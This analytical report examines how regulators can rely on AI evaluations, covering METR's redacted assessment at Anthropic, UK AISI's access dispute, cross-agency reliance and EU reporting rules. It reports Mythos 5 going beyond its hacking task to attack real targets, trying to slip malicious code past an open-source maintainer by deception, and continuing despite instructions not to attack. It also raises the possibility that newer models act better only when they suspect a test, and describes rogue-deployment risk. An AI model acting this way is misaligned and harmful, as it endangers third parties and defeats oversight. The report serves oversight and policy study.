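### Why METR thought it was still an advance

METR argues the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier work with developers. Some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval. The new assessment also covered whole companies and did not depend on a public release, so METR could repeat it at regular intervals, including for models the public never sees. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

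This case is persuasive up to a point. METR ran its own tests on the companies' models, which is better evidence than reading about the companies' tests. It also published the uncomfortable conclusion that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR added that the agents could not have made such a deployment hard to shut down. This warning deserves weight despite the redactions, as does a developer's own report of an alarming result.

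In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that less depends on their judgement calls. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could draw their own conclusions and notice if the evaluator had been too friendly to the developer. She accepts that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible.

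A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask each company for METR's private report, compare it with the published one, and ask whether any other company had received a private report and then withdrawn.

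## METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic and the evidence withheld from readers

METR's next assessment covered a single company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, some of its staff worked at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. Progress could then outpace tests and safeguards. The evidence was in Anthropic's internal records, so no outsider could repeat the work.

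### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, and its work came to roughly six months of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, compared with the one METR had managed before publishing its first review in 2025. It also examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

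Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It therefore had no fee to lose, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill if it wants to do another assessment inside the company.

On 15 October, nine weeks into the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand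 its systems as well as it does.

Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had set out this approach in a statement on 14 October. The arrangement was better for readers than the one in the four-company pilot, where companies removed some details without any notice in the text.

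### How much faster Anthropic was improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a checkable answer. Much research isn't well specified, because the researcher must first decide which question is worth asking.

The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. The table converts each figure Bot Mutiny reports into the number of months Anthropic would have needed, at the earlier pace, to make the progress it would now make in a year.

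| Figure | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 16 to 36 |

The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but assumes that METR analysed them correctly. Changing the analysis shifts the estimate at least as much as the scatter does, and the lowest estimates imply almost no speedup at Anthropic. A regulator who quotes only the interval will therefore understate METR's uncertainty.

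METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. This is plausible because Anthropic's own test of an older Claude model produced less than half the score METR had obtained on the same four RE-Bench tasks. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide to real progress. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its rivals.

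METR's chart shows the acceleration more clearly than outsiders could have by testing the models on sale, because it includes unreleased models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The finding therefore depends partly on scores from inside the company, for models that a government tester may never see.

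According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were probably not looking for evidence to fit a prior belief. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes METR's conclusion to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment. The team was small, so a regulator would want to know whether anyone disagreed and why.

Within weeks, accounts of the figures had already changed. Chan and Huamani open by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, and mention well-specified tasks only later. METR gave 1.3 and 3 as rough limits on how fast Anthropic was already improving compared with the past. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) presents them as a possible further acceleration, which is a far more alarming claim.

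### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI's extra help accounts for 0.8 of the added 1, and without it the pace would have been 1.2. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without that help (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3 times. Both results assume that the contributions of AI and everything else can be added together.

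Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without the extra help, so METR had to infer it from internal data and from what staff told it. Staff may not know, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial, described in the previous section, thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR knows that result well, and its estimate deserves respect as an informed opinion, but a regulator should not treat it as a measurement.

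### What readers could not see

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says the table or notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected. As a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

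The main gaps between what METR examined and what reached the public are these:

| Subject | What METR examined | What readers received |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | The estimate, its uncertainty and the effect of other analysis choices |
| AI's share of the speed-up | Internal analyses, data on AI use and interviews | A rough percentage and a warning that it is uncertain |
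| Possible bottlenecks | Internal evidence on what might slow progress | METR's conclusion, without the analysis |
| Anthropic's August risk report | The private version | Some of its wording and a figure METR calculated from it |
| Overall risk | All of this and other confidential data | METR's conclusions, without most of the evidence it found most informative |

Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing, which is probably the most serious loss. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Whether METR is right matters more to a government than the exact pace of progress last October, and readers cannot determine that from the published speed-up.

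A company's current speedup from AI doesn't show how much faster better AI could make it. Suppose the same project used to take each of two companies 100 days. At the first, 50 of those days are spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, so the project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days. At the second, AI cannot shorten 10 of the days and makes the rest of the work twice as fast, so the project takes 10 + 45 = 55 days. Both companies now work about 1.8 times as fast as before, but better AI could make the second up to ten times as fast as it originally was, and the first no more than twice as fast.

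Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions matter more, because a second reader is more likely to reach a different conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear. No regulator had the chance to interpret the redacted evidence for itself.

Cotra had set a demanding standard for such work six weeks earlier, when she said that anyone who carefully read METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment cannot do the same because some of the evidence was withheld from them.

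### Anthropic's public and private wording in August

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written in private. Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its production codebases, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) noted. The report rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described that rating as made with noticeably less conviction than before, because the models had outgrown the best task-based tests. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research therefore mattered more.

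The public version of Anthropic's report said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

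Anthropic's public wording left out considerable uncertainty, as a rough calculation shows. If its estimate was 1.97 and the uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. If Anthropic privately lowered its best guess to 1.8 because it thought the estimate was too high, the chance would still be about 25%. The 0.3 is invented, but any sizeable uncertainty gives a similar result. Anthropic told the public flatly that the figure was not above 2, even though its private account implied that it plausibly was.

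The public wording was misleading because it left out information where the omission mattered most. Anthropic can fairly reply that it reported its best guess and that a speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2. But a speed-up of 1.2 is also less than 2, and readers could not tell which was closer to the truth. The February staff survey had the same fault, since its lowest answer covered every probability below 50%.

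Confidentiality doesn't explain the omission well. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information when the comparison between the two versions appeared in November, so it evidently did not consider the comparison too dangerous to publish by then. In August, Anthropic could have written "close to 2, and possibly above it" without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

Anthropic deserves some credit for candour because it gave METR the private version and allowed the unflattering comparison to appear. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the public report disclosed a good deal of alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld, but his favourable verdict assumed that the company was not silently omitting the worst. The wording about the factor of 2 is one case where the public version was more reassuring than the private one, and readers can't check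 how many others there are in 186 pages.

The difference matters because crossing a threshold has consequences under developers' safety policies. In its separate review of the August report's section on automated research, also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning has to come before the danger to be useful. Cotra, who read the assessment but did not take part in it, went further. She wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

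### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This argument is serious because data on how a leading company divides its computing power between stages of training, and on which investments paid off, could save a rival months of experiments. If the danger is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing such data could increase it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down.

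The same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. Anthropic was preparing to go public when the report came out. A finding that its research pace had doubled might alarm regulators but attract investors, so the company's agreement with it is weaker evidence than an admission that could only hurt the company. The finding may still be correct, but this is a reason to want the underlying data.

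Cotra argues for openness partly because companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety practices mostly from what they publish. This is a good reason for a company to publish how it monitors its models or trains them to behave, but a weaker reason to release data on what makes research faster, since competitors could use that data to speed up. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

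His proposal exposes the weak point in Anthropic's argument. The danger of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government body that would keep it confidential than to withhold it from the public.

### The British committee's request

The request came from Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers business and science. On 27 November he sent a letter to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. He asked for the unredacted report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal.

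On the day of the deadline, White (2026) sent a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide either the report or the missing information. White gives a single justification for all the redactions rather than addressing each one, describing the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to accelerate other developers. White says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

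Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said Anthropic could still give the committee a confidential copy, which he requested by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, although a committee of politicians may not be the ideal reader. Its members change, they have few technical staff, and any leak could do the damage Anthropic describes. The committee also has few practical ways to make a company in San Francisco comply. It would be more workable for UK AISI, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, to read the full report and tell the committee whether the public version is a fair summary. American audit inspectors do something similar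 when they examine an audit firm's files, but nobody currently inspects METR's.

### What a regulator can conclude from the public version

A regulator with only the public report can reasonably accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since late 2025. METR published the estimate with its uncertainty and showed how other choices would change it, and Anthropic broadly agrees with the result. The size of the acceleration is much less certain, so a regulator could reasonably plan for anything from a modest increase to a tripling, but would be unwise to base a rule on the 1.9 figure.

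The claims about AI's share of the acceleration and the absence of bottlenecks depend much more on trust in METR. That trust has some basis, since METR had wide access, took no fee and published a conclusion about the early warning threshold that Anthropic probably didn't want. METR's warning that progress could speed up further is enough to justify precautions that impose little burden, such as requiring Anthropic to report its pace of improvement every few months. For a more drastic measure, such as an order to stop training, a regulator would need evidence it had examined itself.

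METR's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low calls for more caution. It covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July, and if the pace of development has doubled, it will go out of date about twice as fast as it would have before. A regulator should ask for a new assessment before applying that conclusion to the models Anthropic has built since.

White reports that Amodei has called for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The limits of the public evidence would make such a law hard to enforce. Suppose it set the limit at twice the earlier rate. METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9 times that rate, so Anthropic could be well below the limit or well above it, depending on the analysis. To enforce the law, an official would need to fix the method of measurement in advance and see the internal scores that go into it.

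## Government testers relying on each other's findings

A government that can't test an AI model itself can ask for the findings of another government that has tested it. Britain had reason to consider this in September 2026, when UK AISI lost its early access to a new Anthropic model.

### How UK AISI lost early access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

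Anthropic said only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official told Politico the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

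UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and would need legislation to get it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Such a law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering this one there.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two news reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was probably at least a month, since Kelly's article appeared on 9 September. But UK AISI could not have used all of that time, because it had paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident in July. It announced only on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Even with a guaranteed right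 of access, Britain would have lacked some of its own results for part of September.

### What UK AISI could have learned from others

CAISI, the US federal unit that tests AI models, was one possible source of findings. In late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and UK AISI tested two American models together and published joint reports.

In 2025 CAISI's most detailed public reports were about Chinese models. Its September evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. UK AISI could have run those tests itself, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. It needed help with American models that it could not download, and CAISI published much less about those.

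If reports from June 2026 that CAISI had stopped reporting publicly are correct, outsiders would have even less information. CAISI could still send results to UK AISI privately, but British legislators and banks would then depend on UK AISI to tell them what CAISI had found and how.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, but in 2025 the Commerce Department also gave it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. It therefore has a national interest in what its tests find. Its results may still be correct, but a British official should want to see the evidence when CAISI reports that an American model is safe.

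The developer was another possible source. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, separate from the one at UK AISI, in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic also built simulated tasks that recreated parts of these incidents, and reported how often newer models misbehaved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that UK AISI later ran itself. The results show how well Anthropic's figures would have substituted for UK AISI's own.

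| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider in UK AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 80% | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | About 30% | 1% |

Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that the newer models had improved. But Mythos 5.1 misbehaved a little over a third as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation, and one two-hundredth as often in UK AISI's. Anthropic's task had no solution within the permitted scope, which may have put more pressure on models to break the rules. UK AISI used 100 varied scenarios and counted a different kind of action.

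An official who relied on Anthropic's 30% figure in September would have been right about the direction of change but far from the figure UK AISI obtained. Anthropic's figure was the more alarming one, so the gap does not suggest that the company was hiding a problem. Neither figure measures how often Mythos 5.1 would misbehave in ordinary use. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic cautioned against reading its simulation as such a measure.

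### The rules medicines agencies use

Few countries have enough staff to assess every new drug, so medicines agencies have long used each other's work. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) sets out principles for this and distinguishes between work-sharing, reliance and recognition.

In work-sharing, agencies divide up a task, such as assessing one company's application. UK AISI and CAISI could split the testing of a new model, with one covering its knowledge of biology and the other its hacking ability. Each would save months of work. But if they divided everything, only one agency would test each ability, so they would need some overlap to catch each other's mistakes.

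Under recognition, an agency accepts another agency's decision. The WHO says it should do so only with evidence that the other agency's requirements are enough to meet its own. This would be hard to apply to AI because CAISI does not license models, so it makes no decision for Britain to accept. Also, the White House's stated purpose in September was to secure American systems, so a British hospital that runs software no American agency uses would gain little from knowing that those systems were ready.

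Reliance is the best fit. The relying agency gives significant weight to another agency's assessment but makes its own decision and remains fully accountable for it. If UK AISI told ministers that a model posed little risk because CAISI had found none, and CAISI was wrong, UK AISI would have to answer for the advice, just as a lead auditor would after taking full responsibility for another firm's work.

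An agency with this responsibility needs to see the evidence behind another agency's conclusion. Since January 2024, the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, has offered a faster route for drugs already approved by certain foreign regulators. It can decide in as little as 60 days, but it expects to see the foreign regulator's assessment as well as the approval, and it can still refuse. The equivalent for AI would be CAISI's full report, including the tasks, the number of attempts and at least a sample of the transcripts.

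Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle to sharing findings than it looks. Drug companies often let one agency send its confidential assessment to another. AI developers could do the same, since a confidential exchange between agencies would not help their competitors.

A relying agency also has to hear about corrections. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its own incidents looked closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it now thought that the model's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. An agency that had seen only the July explanation would still be treating a problem with the model as a problem with the test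 equipment. Medicines agencies deal with this by tracking a drug after approval, including changes to its warnings and manufacture. AI institutes would need to keep a list of who had received each finding so that they could send corrections.

### Whether it is the same model

Before a medicines agency relies on another's assessment, it must confirm that both are looking at essentially the same product. For example, the drug should have the same ingredients, strength and form, and come from the same manufacturing process. The WHO allows justified differences, but someone has to assess their effect. The manufacturer plays a large part in confirming that the products match because it knows what it sent to each agency.

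Two agencies that test an AI model under the same name may have tested different versions. In May 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, UK AISI tested a newer version of it. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An agency that relied on results for the first version would have underestimated the newer one.

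Two models with different names may also be largely the same. Mythos 5 lacks some of the filters that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, a related model that is more widely available. In its July tests, UK AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so it was testing what iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* calls a "Model without safety filters". Anthropic applied some of its safety results for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 "by extension".

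Whether testers can apply a finding about one model to the other depends on the result. If testers working without filters fail to get dangerous help from Mythos 5, users of Fable 5 will probably fail too, since filters can only make it harder. If the testers succeed, the filters on Fable 5 may still stop its users. Failure to get dangerous help from Fable 5 is little evidence about Mythos 5, or about a stolen copy of the model run without filters.

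The WHO's list has no close equivalent to test settings, because drugs don't gain new abilities from internet access as AI agents do. UK AISI allowed open internet access in its hacking tests until the July incident and has since restricted it, so its results from before and after that change are not strictly comparable. If CAISI still allowed open access, the two bodies could test the same model and reach different conclusions without either making an error.

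A developer that gives a model to both institutes could settle much of this by signing a statement of which version each received, which filters were active and what has changed since. The institutes would have to supply the details of their own settings.

### What joint tests have shown so far

The best way to find out how far one institute can rely on another is to have both test the same model. The US and UK institutes did this with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The Americans found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older reference model. The British used a largely private set of 47 challenges, and o1 showed no such lead. An official who had seen only the American report would have thought that hacking ability had risen noticeably, which the British results did not show.

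The two institutes chose different challenges, so neither result refutes the other. Cryptography may help explain the difference. In the American tests, o1's extra successes included three cryptography problems that no reference model had solved, so a set with more cryptography would favour o1. Simply averaging the two institutes' scores would have hidden this detail.

A wider network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to compare methods for testing general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In the second, in February 2025, participants tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. People and another AI model both judged whether the answers were safe, and the AI judge's reliability compared with the human judges varied. An institute that relies on a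 safety score from abroad therefore needs to know who or what assigned it.

The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The participants deliberately focused more on problems of method than on how well the models did.

These exercises have taught the institutes much about testing, but they do not show how often two institutes would generally agree on whether a model is dangerous. In the language exercise, for instance, Kenya tested in Kiswahili and Korea tested in Korean, so their results measured different things. The models also had publicly available weights, and agreement on such models may not carry over to unreleased ones that each institute can test for a few weeks under its own terms.

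Chemistry laboratories check each other by analysing samples whose contents only the organiser knows. AI institutes could do the same if an organiser prepared several versions of a model, trained a hidden dangerous ability into some of them, and sent them all to each institute. The results would show how many of the altered versions each institute caught, how many false alarms it raised, and whether the institutes all missed the same ones. An institute that missed most of them would be a poor one to rely on, even if it had a good reputation.

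### Two reports on one incident

Agencies sometimes have to rely on each other's accounts of events that nobody can repeat. UK AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July 2026 are an unusually well-documented case because both the institute and the developer published analyses.

UK AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* records 10 runs in which a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules.

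On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. UK AISI's August figures imply the same number, since one of the 10 runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's agreement is useful because it had a reason to dispute the figure and did not. But both figures come from the same set of runs, so the agreement adds no evidence about how often Mythos 5 would do the same in another test.

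The analyses by UK AISI and Anthropic were partly independent. The two groups ran different experiments, and AISI (2026) says in a summary of its findings that Anthropic performed its analysis independently. But Järviniemi and colleagues, who wrote UK AISI's full report, also say that they worked closely with Anthropic and that the two groups shared and discussed findings. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts.

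They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved worse than the other models they compared it with, and that it reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it carry on. UK AISI tested this by restarting the task in a simulation with altered notes. Even with 16 changes, many of them suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

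Anthropic had run a similar experiment on one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. This result is better corroboration than the matching count because the two teams started from different events. However, the evidence still covers only one model, and the teams used similar methods.

Anthropic and UK AISI differed over why newer Anthropic models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training had contributed. In its September assessment, it had reported that more training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioural test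 in only 2% of runs of UK AISI's simulation, while the newer models did so much more often.

Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic has the training records needed to investigate its explanation, but it also benefits if that explanation is right. UK AISI has less to gain, but it lacked information about how Anthropic trained the models. Until someone independent has examined the training records, another government should accept that the newer models did better in these tests and leave open whether they would do better elsewhere.

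UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for further review. METR may well settle disputes about what the model did and how to interpret its reasoning, but a third reading of the same runs can't show whether they were typical. A report of separate events would help more with that, and a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as UK AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

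### Several agencies, one source

News coverage of the White House request shows how one source can look like several. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a Reuters story that relayed Politico's report, so the three outlets provided only one source. Bloomberg provided a second, a British official who confirmed the request. Accounts of the reversal in October initially relied only on the Telegraph's report, and Reuters got no immediate response from the administration or the companies. Firmer support came on 23 October, when Järviniemi and colleagues published results for Mythos 5.1, so UK AISI evidently had access to that model by then.

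A developer might give a test result to CAISI, which includes it in a briefing to UK AISI, which mentions it to the institutes in Japan and Canada. Even if each agency describes the result accurately, a minister who receives reassuring letters from all four could easily believe that four teams had tested the model.

How much a second clean report changes the probabilities depends heavily on where it came from. The table shows this for the 1,000 models from the first section, of which 200 are dangerous, and a test that misses 20% of the dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. The third row assumes that the second agency reruns the same test, misses 80% of the dangerous models that the first agency missed, and clears 99% of the harmless models that the first agency cleared.

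| Source of the clean reports | Dangerous models among those cleared | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| One agency's test | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| One agency's test, which a second agency forwards | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| Two agencies running the same test | 32 of 784 | 4% |
| Two agencies with tests whose errors are unrelated | 8 of 730 | 1% |

If five agencies ran tests with unrelated errors and all found nothing dangerous, the chance of danger would be about 1 in 10,000. If four of them had only forwarded the first one's result, the chance would still be 1 in 20.

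In practice, agencies that run their own tests will usually fall between the last two rows of the table, because they share tools. Several national institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This makes results easier to compare and saves each institute from building its own system. But a fault in Inspect could produce the same wrong answer in several countries, and their agreement would make the error harder to notice.

 

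Government testers may also depend on the developer whose models they are testing. UK AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulated tests of eight models, five of them Anthropic's, including Opus 5 itself. If Opus 5 tends to write scenarios that newer Claude models easily recognise as artificial, those models would look better behaved than they are. Another institute that repeated the tests with Opus 5 would find the same apparent improvement. Using a different company's model to run them would be a better check.

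Agencies could prevent much of the confusion over shared findings by stating with each one whether they ran the test themselves, reran someone else's, reviewed its transcripts or only passed on the result. They should also name the original source, so that a minister who receives four reassuring letters can see whether they are all based on the same test.

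## Laws that have regulators read developers' reports

In most of the AI cases so far, outsiders saw a developer's evidence because the developer chose to share it. Anthropic could refuse when a House of Commons committee asked for METR's unredacted report, and the commitments American developers made to the White House in September 2026 are voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make some reporting compulsory. These laws all leave most testing to the developer but differ greatly in what an official can do about a doubtful report.

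### What developers report to the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

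The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires a company to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all test results relevant to those risks and explain how the testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's full ability. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets.

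For each relevant test, the company also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five are enough to reveal a common fault. If half the runs failed because a tool crashed, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will show a crash. But if the model cheated in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing an example is only about 10%, and the AI Office would need about 150 samples to raise that chance to 95%. The Office can ask for more, but the company draws the samples, so officials have to trust that it drew them at random.

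A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must first send an interim version, which must give its reasons for going ahead with the release but need not include the test results. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before any official sees its results. After that, the company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must do so sooner if an incident or a change to the model seriously weakens the company's argument.

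### Excuses for having no outside evaluator

The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well, but it accepts two excuses for their absence.

A company doesn't need outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise it. The company makes this comparison itself and defends it in its report. If it draws out the new model's abilities poorly, the low scores could help excuse it from the outside tests that might have revealed the mistake. The reference model may never have had an outside test either, because a model on the market before the Code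 appeared can qualify.

The other excuse is that the company searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow. A company could also end up with this excuse because its terms put qualified evaluators off, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms it offered.

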